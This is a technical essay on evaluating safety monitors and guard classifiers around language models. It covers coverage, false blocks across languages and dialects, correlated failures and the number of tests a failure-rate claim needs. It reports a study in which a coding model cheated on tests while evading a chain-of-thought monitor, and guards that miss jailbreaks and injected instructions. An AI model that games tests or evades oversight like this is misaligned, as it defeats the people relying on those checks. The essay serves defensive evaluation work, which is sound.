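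The theorems also don't cover failure rates. In them, a monitor either enforces a rule or doesn't, whereas the chat product's claim allows one failure in 500. Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical substitute. Their monitor groups a network's recorded internal states into regions of good and bad behaviour and, for each region, puts an upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict at a stated confidence. The developer must also estimate how often future inputs will fall inside the known regions, and the paper leaves combining this estimate with the error bounds to future work. The result would hold only for inputs drawn from the same source as the recorded ones, and an attacker has no reason to use only such inputs.

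Learned monitors also combine less predictably than ideal ones. Schneider showed that several halting monitors in series enforce all their rules. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested a chain of safeguards around small language models, in which a final check decides whether to release each answer. When they kept every safeguard but stopped passing the retrieved evidence to the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed this drop, because the final check relied on information from an earlier stage.

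### Sorting the results

The table applies only if the base model receives the same inputs and settings as in its tests. If the developer has edited the system prompt or changed the model's computation, even the results in the first two rows need retesting.

| Result for the base model | Use for the wrapped system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | Upper bound, after adding the fallback's new harm | Withholding answers can only remove harmful ones |
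| Capability ceiling | Upper bound, unless the wrapper adds tools or a stronger model | Users get no more than the base model and fallback can produce |
| Benchmark accuracy | Measured correction | The monitor may block correct answers |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Measured correction | False blocks add to the model's own refusals |
| Calibration | New test | The answers that pass are a selected group |
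| Equal treatment of user groups | New test | Blocks may fall unevenly |
| Latency | New test | Monitors take time, and blocks change what runs |
| Multi-step behaviour | New test | One block changes all later inputs |

A *capability ceiling* is a finding that the base model can't do some dangerous task even with skilled help. It still holds however much the monitor blocks, but other parts of a wrapper can invalidate it. A model that can't recall a synthesis step may find it with a search tool. If a router sends the hardest requests to a stronger model, the ceiling has to come from tests of that model. The fallback model has to be tested too, since an older model isn't necessarily weaker at every task.

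The developer can correct an accuracy score without running the base model again, by replaying the saved questions and answers through the monitor. Suppose the model scored 80% on a benchmark, the monitor blocks 3% of the questions and the fallback refuses them all. The wrapped system then scores between 77% and 80%, depending on how many of the blocked answers were right. The score may barely change on a general benchmark but fall by many points on a virology one, so the developer has to correct each benchmark's score separately.

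*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, shows why one correction may not suit every language. GPT-4o declined 0.44% of the open-ended questions overall, but 1.50% of those in Swahili and 2.00% of those in Zulu. A low score in Zulu could therefore partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The newer GPT-5.4 declined only 0.06% overall. *HealMed* cautions that these differences in refusal rates may reflect the provider's policies as well as the model's behaviour.

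To calculate how often the whole system rejects harmless requests, the developer needs to know how often the base model and the monitor reject the same ones. If the base model refuses 1% of harmless requests and the monitor blocks 2%, the system rejects 2% if the monitor blocks every request the base model would have refused, and 3% if it blocks none of them.

*Calibration* means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the base model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 of them are correct. If the monitor blocks 20 of the correct answers, 70 of the remaining 80 (87.5%) are correct, and the model looks overconfident. If it blocks the 10 wrong answers instead, the model looks underconfident. The calibration test and the block rate are not enough to predict which will happen.

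A monitor can also raise or lower latency. An output monitor that holds back the text delays the first word, but an input monitor may return a refusal sooner than the base model could have answered. In a multi-step task, an agent may try another route after the monitor blocks its command, and the original test contains no record of what it does next. Retries and long sessions therefore need tests of the whole system.

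### False blocks across languages and groups

In the example with a million requests, 96% of the monitor's blocks were false. The monitor blocked 2% of harmless requests on average, which could also hide large differences. For example, it could block 14% of harmless requests in one language and 1.5% of the rest, and still average 2% if that language made up 4% of harmless requests. The rise in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* reported for Claude.ai is the same kind of average.

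An input classifier's false-positive rate can vary widely between languages. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own input classifiers, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 16.2% in a group of European and Semitic languages, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian languages. A classifier five times as large still flagged 60.7% of the harmless prompts in Indian languages.

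The report's text compares these figures with an English rate of 4.3%, which makes every other group look worse than English. But that rate is the smaller classifier's average on seven other benchmarks. The English rate in the same table as these figures is 22.1%, and the European and Semitic group does better than that. The gap between the two English rates, both for the same classifier, also shows how much a false-block rate depends on which harmless prompts the testers choose. None of these figures estimates the rate on a product's ordinary traffic.

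Astroware attributes the high rates to a shortage of harmful training examples in the affected languages, but its own data don't fit that explanation well. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the training data for Indian languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, but only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 22.5%. The false positives seem real. When the company reviewed its classifiers' errors on English benchmarks, it attributed 77% of the apparent misses to mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, but only 3% of the apparent false positives. However, it judged the errors by its own policy.

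In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested how the language of a user's instruction affects monitors that check an agent's actions. They took 1,220 recorded agent steps, translated only the instruction into five languages and left the actions and correct verdicts unchanged, so any change in a monitor's verdict beyond its ordinary noise came from the language. Nemotron 3.5 30B, a mid-sized open monitor, blocked 4.7 percentage points more of the harmless steps in German and 5.0 more in Amharic, but almost no more in French. Nemotron Nano 9B, a smaller monitor, hardly changed its false blocks but missed 7.4 points more of the attacks in Amharic. Monitors built on frontier models shifted by about a point at most.

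Translation into Turkish raised the false-block rate of a monitor called TS-Guard by 2.8 points overall, but for one instruction the share of steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. A person who gave that instruction in Turkish would find the agent nearly unusable. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most consistent monitor across languages because the user's request had no effect on its verdicts, which stayed the same even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request altogether. That would be a weakness wherever the safety of an action depends on what the user asked for.

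Dialects of one language can matter as much as separate languages. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite prompts for image generators in five English dialects. NSFW-T, an open text filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. One prompt described an unmade bed with a laptop on it, and its toxicity score rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the wording changed to African American English. However, the filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless prompts in standard English, but it caught fewer toxic prompts in Jamaican and African American English than in standard English.

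To check whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did on a numerical similarity measure. Dialect raised flag rates by up to 28 points more than the typos did. The prompts were machine-generated, though, and people who speak these dialects may write differently when they ask for a picture. The bias is long established. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found that all of them predicted abuse more often in African American English.

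Testers also have to decide what they mean by equal treatment. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate-speech classifiers. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But that 10.4% was only 13 statements, and 8 of them involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed. When only the identity in a statement changed, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, which suggests that GLM doesn't penalise the mention of Black people as such. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur still gets blocked, so a claim about how the product treats its users has to be tested on what those users write.

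The base model itself can refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, with no separate monitor, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. A monitor adds to these rates only when it blocks prompts the model would have answered, and it could add up to its whole false-block rate. To measure this increase, the developer has to record, for each group, whether the model refused each prompt and whether the monitor blocked it.

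## Measuring the monitor on this model's own failures

Comparing what the model did with what the monitor did also gives the monitor's coverage, which can be written as a probability:

coverage = P(the monitor stops the output in time, given that the base model's output is harmful)

Under the condition, an output counts only if this base model produces it with its recorded prompt and settings and it would do the harm named in the claim. A request that the model refuses by itself doesn't count, even if the request looks dangerous. An alarm that comes after the user has read the answer counts as a miss.

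### Why a benchmark score is a different number

Public benchmarks for monitors consist of harmful and harmless texts that someone has collected or written. A monitor's *recall* on a benchmark is the share of the harmful texts that it flags. To see how recall differs from coverage, sort the base model's failures into types. If type 1 makes up a share w₁ of the failures and the monitor stops a share c₁ of them, and so on for the other types, then

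coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

The shares w depend on the base model. A benchmark replaces them with whatever mix its makers chose.

The mix matters because a monitor can be far better at detecting one type than another. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the open guard model LlamaGuard detected 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and 27.4% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page).

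Suppose this guard monitors two base models. Model A answers many plain requests, so they make up 90% of its failures and jailbreaks make up 10%. Model B refuses nearly all plain requests, so it fails less often, but 90% of its failures are jailbreaks. If LlamaGuard's rates hold for the requests on which each model fails, its coverage is 91% for A and 36% for B.

Those rates may be too high, because the requests the model fails to refuse could also be the hardest for the guard to detect. *False Floors* (2026) found that, for one Claude model, the attack template that succeeded most often was also flagged least often. The templates also differed in scenario, which may explain part of the pattern.

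A benchmark score also depends on how the testers set up the monitor. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.128 with its original threshold and 0.814 after recalibration. An F1 score is high only if a monitor catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Nearly every guard in the comparison also did better when it judged the same text as a model's response rather than as a user's request.

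### Collecting failures and replaying them

To measure coverage directly, the developer needs a collection of the base model's own failures. The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the monitors off, run the base model in its recorded configuration on requests that match the claim, and save every exchange.
2. Grade the answers with the claim's marking scheme. In each harmful answer, mark the point at which the user would have read enough to do harm.
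3. Feed the saved exchanges to the monitor at its release threshold, in the same pieces in which it will receive them in the product.
4. Count a success only if the system withholds the text before the marked point, and divide the successes by the number of harmful answers.
5. Run the monitor on a sample of ordinary traffic, read everything it blocks, and count the harmless items.

Replaying saved answers through the monitor is better than asking the questions again, because a model that samples its words may write a harmless answer the second time. Replay is also accurate for a single question, since a monitor that only withholds text doesn't change what the model writes. If the monitor is an activation probe, the developer also has to run the saved text through the base model again, at the same numerical precision, to recreate the activations.

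The fourth step counts stops rather than alarms because an alarm is useful only if the rest of the system acts on it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting their input check record its rejections without enforcing them. The share of harmful requests the whole system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, although the input check was the same.

Collecting enough failures takes the most work. In the invented assurance case, the monitor stopped 96 of the 100 usable answers counted as failures, so its true coverage is plausibly between about 90% and 99%. The contract required at least 93%, which 100 failures can't establish. With 400 failures and the same success rate, the lower end would be just above 93%. But this base model fails on 2% of requests, so someone would have to grade about 20,000 answers to find 400 failures.

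Failures are easier to collect from a *helpful-only variant*, a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, which developers use to measure capability. It produces hundreds of failures, but most would be answers to plain questions that the released model refuses, so the coverage figure would describe the variant. The same problem arises if the developer fills the collection with successful attacks and then applies the coverage figure to ordinary users.

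The test must also exclude any failures that the developer used to build the monitor. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* how to build a monitor from a model's weaknesses. They add haze and blur to pictures of road signs in many combinations, run the sign classifier on each degraded set, and label the set by the classifier's score. A score above 70% means normal operation, 40% to 70% means a lower top speed, and below 40% means the car must stop driving itself. A second network learns to predict these labels from the pictures. Under this process, a developer who retrains the classifier must also build new monitors.

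This ties the monitor to the right model, but each picture gets the label of its whole set, so the monitor learns to recognise conditions in which the classifier does badly on average. If the classifier misreads a clear stop sign, the correct label for that picture is still "normal operation". A monitor can therefore score well on the labels and still miss individual mistakes.

A coverage figure should also come with a false-block rate. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports more usable false-block rates for four guards on one set of harmless prompts, from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Its own guard wrongly flagged 1.6%, and most of those flagged prompts did not lead current models to do anything unsafe.

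### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that put coverage and false blocks on one scale. They start from two scores for everything that follows an input: a safety score, which is low if someone gets hurt, and a mission score, which is low if the system doesn't do its job. Averaged over all inputs,

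- safety gain = safety score with the monitor − safety score without it
- residual hazard = safety score of a perfect model − safety score with the monitor
- availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the base model alone. If every output is either harmful or harmless and a block removes the harm completely, each measure is a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share on which the model fails and the monitor blocks the output, residual hazard is the share on which the model fails and the monitor doesn't block, and availability cost is the share on which the monitor blocks a good output. Coverage is then safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

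In the earlier example with a million requests, the monitor blocked 900 of 1,000 harmful answers and 19,980 harmless ones. Simple counting gives a safety gain of 0.0009, a residual hazard of 0.0001 and an availability cost of about 0.02. But the fallback also gave 47 harmful answers. The full definitions include those, so the safety gain falls to 0.000853 and the residual hazard rises to 0.000147. Coverage stays at 90% because it describes only the monitor.

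The verdict on a monitor can change completely depending on whether the tester counts frames or accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops the car when the camera image loses contrast or when detected objects appear implausibly. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke and sun glare. When they counted frames, the monitor caught about three quarters of those in which the pedestrian detector was wrong, with an availability loss of 0.065. When they counted accidents, 15% of the runs ended in one without the monitor, and the monitor prevented only half of these. Availability fell by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

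Chat products can have the same problem. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and a block ends the session. If the errors are independent, 39% of harmless 50-message sessions will end early. Conversely, a monitor that flags three quarters of harmful sentences may still pass the one harmful sentence the user needed.

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures are valid only for a specific model in a specific domain. They see no guarantee that the same monitoring method would perform as well with another model, and they don't consider model-independent evaluation realistic for safety-critical uses.

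### A better driver behind the same monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a developer cannot measure a monitor's coverage once and rely on that figure as the model improves, because coverage is not a fixed property. They tested this in a driving simulator.

A neural network, saved at five stages of training (C1 to C5), drove the car. All five versions had the same monitor, which contained no machine learning and used LiDAR, a laser sensor that the driving network did not use. The monitor tracked objects ahead, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close. Each version of the network drove in 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points with random routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The lowest traffic level, h0, had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level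 h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles and h3 doubled both.

Each driver first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues recorded its actions and replayed the run with the monitor on. Alarms applied the brakes only from two seconds before the recorded crash, which allowed time to detect the hazard and brake from the top speed of 50 km/h. Braking on an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the run would not have tested whether the monitor could prevent the crash. Coverage was the fraction of the recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

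The comparison between C2 and C5 is the important one:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0: normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| h1: more pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| h2: more vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| h3: more of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

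At every level, the driver improved from C2 to C5 but the monitored car got worse. At h2, crashes without the monitor fell by 26%, while crashes with it rose by 18%. The monitor could correct many of C2's mistakes. C5 made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were of kinds the monitor handled badly. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% and barely changed between the two versions, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

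Averaged over the four levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who combined C5's own crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues offer these numbers as proof that the effect can happen, but say the experiment doesn't establish whether it is common or rare in real systems. The car was immature, and even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic without the monitor. The replay also made it impossible for the monitor to cause a crash, whereas on a real road hard braking can get a car hit from behind. Training didn't always make matters worse, since the monitored car was safer with C5 than with C1 at every level of traffic.

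I expect the effect to be strongest where training and the monitor target the same easy failures, as they often do with language models.

### One monitor on several language models

Training can also increase coverage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They first trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the tests it could see while evading such a monitor. The resulting model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

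They then trained the model further, rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the answer that followed. A second term penalised changes in what the model answered after a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from developing a private code. Neither term used the monitor's verdicts. Afterwards the model cheated on 26.6% of problems, and the same monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 to 17 problems per 100. Without the second term, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the honest solutions.

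The starting model was an extreme case because its training had taught it to hide, but the method also helped with models that had no such training. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether an answer would be unsafe rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, averaged over safe and unsafe answers. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet established whether the gains extend to naturally occurring failures in stronger agents.

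Other studies hold the guard constant and vary the model whose answers it checks. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) had eight language models answer 6,795 harmful queries that came with retrieved documents. It measured how often each guard's verdict on an answer changed when the documents were added to the guard's input. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from gemma-7b-it, a small Google model, but GPT-oss-20B, used as a guard, changed its verdicts most often on those answers. So a developer can't rank base models by how easy they are to monitor with one guard and expect the ranking to hold for another.

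An older study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), suggests one reason. Guards' F1 scores varied significantly with the model that wrote the response, which may be because some guards were trained on responses from only one model. Neither study measured coverage, meaning harmful answers stopped in time, but both give a developer good reason to repeat the replay when changing the base model.

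### What fixed weights leave open

Keeping the weights fixed avoids the change that caused the trouble in the driving experiment. A coverage figure stays usable as long as the same kinds of failures reach the same monitor, but those failures depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in simulated landing images. Their monitor raised an alarm when the network's internal values left the ranges typical of correct detections. On the original test images, their figures imply a coverage of 20%. They then altered the images without changing the network or the monitor. Coverage rose to 34% when the images were very bright. It fell to 6% under heavy noise, where the network failed most often, on 82% of images compared with 20% originally.

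An edit to the system prompt can have a similar effect on a language model. In the chat product, the monitor stopped 96 of the 100 usable answers. Suppose 90 of the 100 were in ordinary prose, and the monitor stopped them all. The other 10 were in unusual formats, such as code comments, and it stopped 6.

The developer now adds two sentences to the system prompt, instructing the model to refuse questions about weapons and to follow the user's formatting requests closely. On the same 5,000 requests, the usable answers in prose fall from 90 to 5, while those in unusual formats rise from 10 to 20. If the monitor performs as before on each type, it stops 5 + 12 = 17 of the 25, a coverage of 68%. The base model's failures have fallen by three quarters, but 8 usable answers now reach users, compared with 4 before and the 1 that a developer relying on the old 96% would expect.

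Edits that only change the wording a monitor sees are probably less dangerous. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded users' instructions in English, no general-purpose guard changed its verdicts more than 1.4 percentage points more often than it did from ordinary noise. For two guards built for agents, the increases were 1.8 and 3.5 points, and two to three times as large when the instructions were translated. However, a new system prompt can also change what the model does wrong, which this experiment didn't test.

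Adding a filter in front of the monitor changes the monitor's coverage too, because the filter removes some failures before the monitor can see them. Zhou and colleagues sent 400 harmful prompts through their system with different checks turned on. With no input or output check, 66 attacks succeeded. The output check alone reduced this to 27, which suggests a coverage of about 59%. With the input check on, one attack succeeded, whether or not the output check was running. One failure is too few to estimate a rate, but it doesn't support applying the 59% to attacks that get past the input check. Zhou and colleagues note that these prompts mainly test the input side.

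The loss isn't always so large. When Dario and colleagues placed two input filters ahead of their monitor, it caught 17% of the remaining errors, compared with 20% when it worked alone. The filters and monitor together caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network got right.

Watching the monitor's scores in live traffic can show that the traffic has changed, which may signal a drop in coverage, but it can miss the same failures that the monitor misses. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares recent scores with a reference sample and raises an alert when the distribution changes. It detected the change in 17 of 20 trials with real jailbreak texts, although the testers had inserted the change at a known point. The method failed on texts with endings crafted to fool the classifier, because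 their scores fell to about 0.01 and looked just like those of safe texts. To find the failures that the monitor misses, the developer has to turn the monitor off in a test, collect the failures again and repeat the replay after any change to the prompt or to an earlier filter.

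## Working out a failure rate for the combined system

Once the developer has a failure rate for the base model and a miss rate for the monitor, the tempting next step is to multiply them. If the model answers 1% of requests harmfully and the monitor misses 6% of harmful answers, harm should reach users on 0.06% of requests. This is correct when the 6%, like the miss rate in the chat product's contracts, comes from the model's own failures, because the calculation is then just the rule for conditional probabilities:

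P(harm reaches the user) = P(base model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the base model failed)

It can be wrong by a large factor when the 6% is an average over other harmful answers, such as those in a benchmark. The fallback in the examples below is a fixed, harmless refusal, so it adds no harmful answers.

### Easy and hard requests

Suppose 90% of requests are easy for both the model and the monitor, and 10% are hard for both. The monitor's miss rate for each kind of request is the chance that it would pass a harmful answer, whether or not this model would write one.

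| Requests | Share of traffic | Base model fails | Monitor would miss | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 1.09% | 5.9% | 0.50% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.064%, or about 1 request in 1,550. The true rate is 0.50%, or 1 in 200, about eight times higher. Hard requests are only a tenth of the traffic, but they cause 92% of the model's failures, and the monitor misses half of those. The monitor therefore catches only 54% of this model's failures, although it would catch 94% of harmful answers if they were spread evenly over the traffic.

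The gap has an exact formula. Let a(x) be the chance that the base model fails on request x, and m(x) the chance that the monitor would miss a harmful answer to x. Then

average of a(x)m(x) = (average of a) × (average of m) + Cov(a, m)

The covariance, Cov(a, m), is the product of a(x)'s and m(x)'s deviations from their averages, averaged over all requests. It is positive when requests that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the monitor. In the example it is 0.437%, and adding the 0.064% gives the true rate.

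### Why separately built parts fail together

The formula comes from research on *design diversity*, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes. If two versions each failed on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why two versions of a program shouldn't be expected to fail independently. They considered all the programmers who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share whose version would fail on input x. If two programmers are picked independently, both their versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average of θ(x)² over all inputs is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. A variance can't be negative, so squaring the average failure rate never overestimates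 the chance that both versions fail, and it is exact only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time. The actual rate is 0.37%, because most failures come from inputs on which most of the programs fail. Once the first program has failed, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

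They also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average improvement does not guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

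*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to versions written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative if one method does well where the other does badly. Both models describe populations of programs, but an AI developer has one base model and one monitor. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formula holds for a particular pair, with the averages taken over inputs alone.

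A negative covariance would be very useful. Suppose the developer replaces the monitor in the example with one that misses 6.5% of harmful answers to easy requests and 0.5% of those to hard requests. Its average miss rate is still 5.9%, but harm reaches users on 0.011% of requests instead of 0.50%. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in advance for a real system. A developer who has collected the base model's failures doesn't need to assume it, because they can replay those failures through the monitor and measure how well it catches them.

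Adding a second monitor raises the same problem. Suppose it has the same miss rates as the first, and the two miss independently on each kind of request. The second monitor then cuts the remaining harm by half, from 0.50% to 0.25%, because nearly all of that harm is on hard requests, where it also misses half. Multiplying by another 5.9% would wrongly predict a cut by a factor of 17. The safe way to assess several monitors is to replay the base model's failures through all of them and count the answers that every monitor misses.

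### Monitors that may contain no fault

For some simple monitors, multiplication is valid without measuring covariance. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how, using the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has two protection systems that can each shut the reactor down. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody would claim that it has no faults, and it was required to fail at most 1 in 1,000 of the times a shutdown is needed. The secondary one is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

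Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and p_B the probability that the simple one is *imperfect*, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The reactor is unprotected only if both systems fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
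3. Imperfection is a fact about the simple system as a whole and is the same on every occasion. It therefore gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this one, and the two probabilities multiply to give p_A × p_B.

The covariance disappears in the third step because one of the two quantities is the same for every input. Littlewood and Rushby apply the same reasoning to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex component. The rate of undetected failures is at most the component's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

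They add an allowance, C, for faults that affect both parts, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. In their example, p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, so the failure probability is about 2 in 100,000. C makes up half of that, so further work on either part alone would reduce the total by less than half. They concede that nobody has experience in assigning probabilities of imperfection. Such a probability measures an assessor's belief, based on proofs, inspection and failure-free tests.

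For some guards around an AI agent, engineers could multiply the agent's failure rate by the chance that the guard is faulty. Suppose an agent tries to write outside its permitted folder in 1 task in 1,000, and engineers who have verified the permission check put the chance that it contains a fault at 1%. They can then claim that a forbidden write succeeds in at most 1 task in 100,000, plus an allowance for shared faults such as a flaw in the operating system.

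A learned classifier doesn't qualify as possibly perfect. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection, and every classifier in the comparisons above has missed something. The classifier's probability of imperfection is therefore 1. The formula still holds, but it gives only the base model's failure rate, with no credit for the monitor.

Even if a monitor's classifier missed nothing in testing, the property its designers chose to check may be a poor guide to the danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The software reset the connection, as specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

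Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a property matches the event it represents varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure the match as a reliability and can't claim perfection. A classifier's score can be much more accurate for plain requests than for disguised ones, and this variation reintroduces the covariance.

### How many requests a claim needs

A claim about a learned monitor therefore has to be based on failure counts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n requests produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

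| Claimed failure rate | Clean requests for 95% confidence | Clean requests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n. If one of the 30,000 requests fails, the test can support a claimed rate no lower than 1.6 in 10,000, and restoring the original claim takes about 47,000 requests in total with no second failure. In the invented assurance case, 4 of 5,000 requests led to a usable answer, so the upper bound is about 9.2/n, or 1 in 546, which just supports the claim of fewer than 1 in 500.

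These figures assume that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the claim covers and that the grading is correct. If graders overlook one harmful answer in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

Establishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests, whether the developer tests the whole system directly or measures the base model's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate separately. With separate measurements, the developer has to show that the base model fails on 1% of requests and that the monitor misses at most 1% of those failures. Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes about 300 failures, all of which the monitor must catch, and a model that fails on 1% of requests has to answer about 30,000 requests to produce that many.

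Combining two bounds also loses some precision. The rule Littlewood and Rushby quote, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", applies here too. In the invented case, the base model's 100 failures in 5,000 requests give an upper bound of about 2.4% on its failure rate, and the monitor's 4 misses in 100 give one of about 8.9% on its miss rate, each with 95% confidence. Multiplying the bounds gives about 1 in 475, and adding the two 5% doubts leaves only 90% confidence. This result is too weak to support the claim of 1 in 500, although the direct count from the same data did support it.

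The developer can find failures faster by testing hard requests. In the earlier example, finding 300 failures would take about 3,000 hard requests, compared with about 27,500 requests from ordinary traffic. However, the base model also fails on easy requests, at a rate of 9 failures per 10,000 requests overall. If nobody has tested the monitor on these failures, the developer has to assume that it misses them all, which rules out claiming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. To bring their assumed contribution down to that level, the developer needs to test the monitor on about 27 easy failures and have it catch them all. Finding that many takes about 27,000 easy requests.

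Concentrating on hard requests works much better for a looser claim. With a limit of 1 in 500, or 20 in 10,000, the developer can assume that the monitor misses every easy failure and still have 11 in 10,000 left for the hard ones. If earlier tests have established the base model's failure rates, about 270 hard requests would be enough, provided the monitor catches all of the roughly 27 failures they produce. The monitor in the example would fail this test because it misses half of the failures on hard requests.

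### Reusing stored failures

Separate measurement saves the most work when the monitor changes. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after a fix, so a direct test has to restart its count of clean requests from zero. If a developer ships ten versions of a monitor and tests each one directly for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, graders must read about 300,000 answers.

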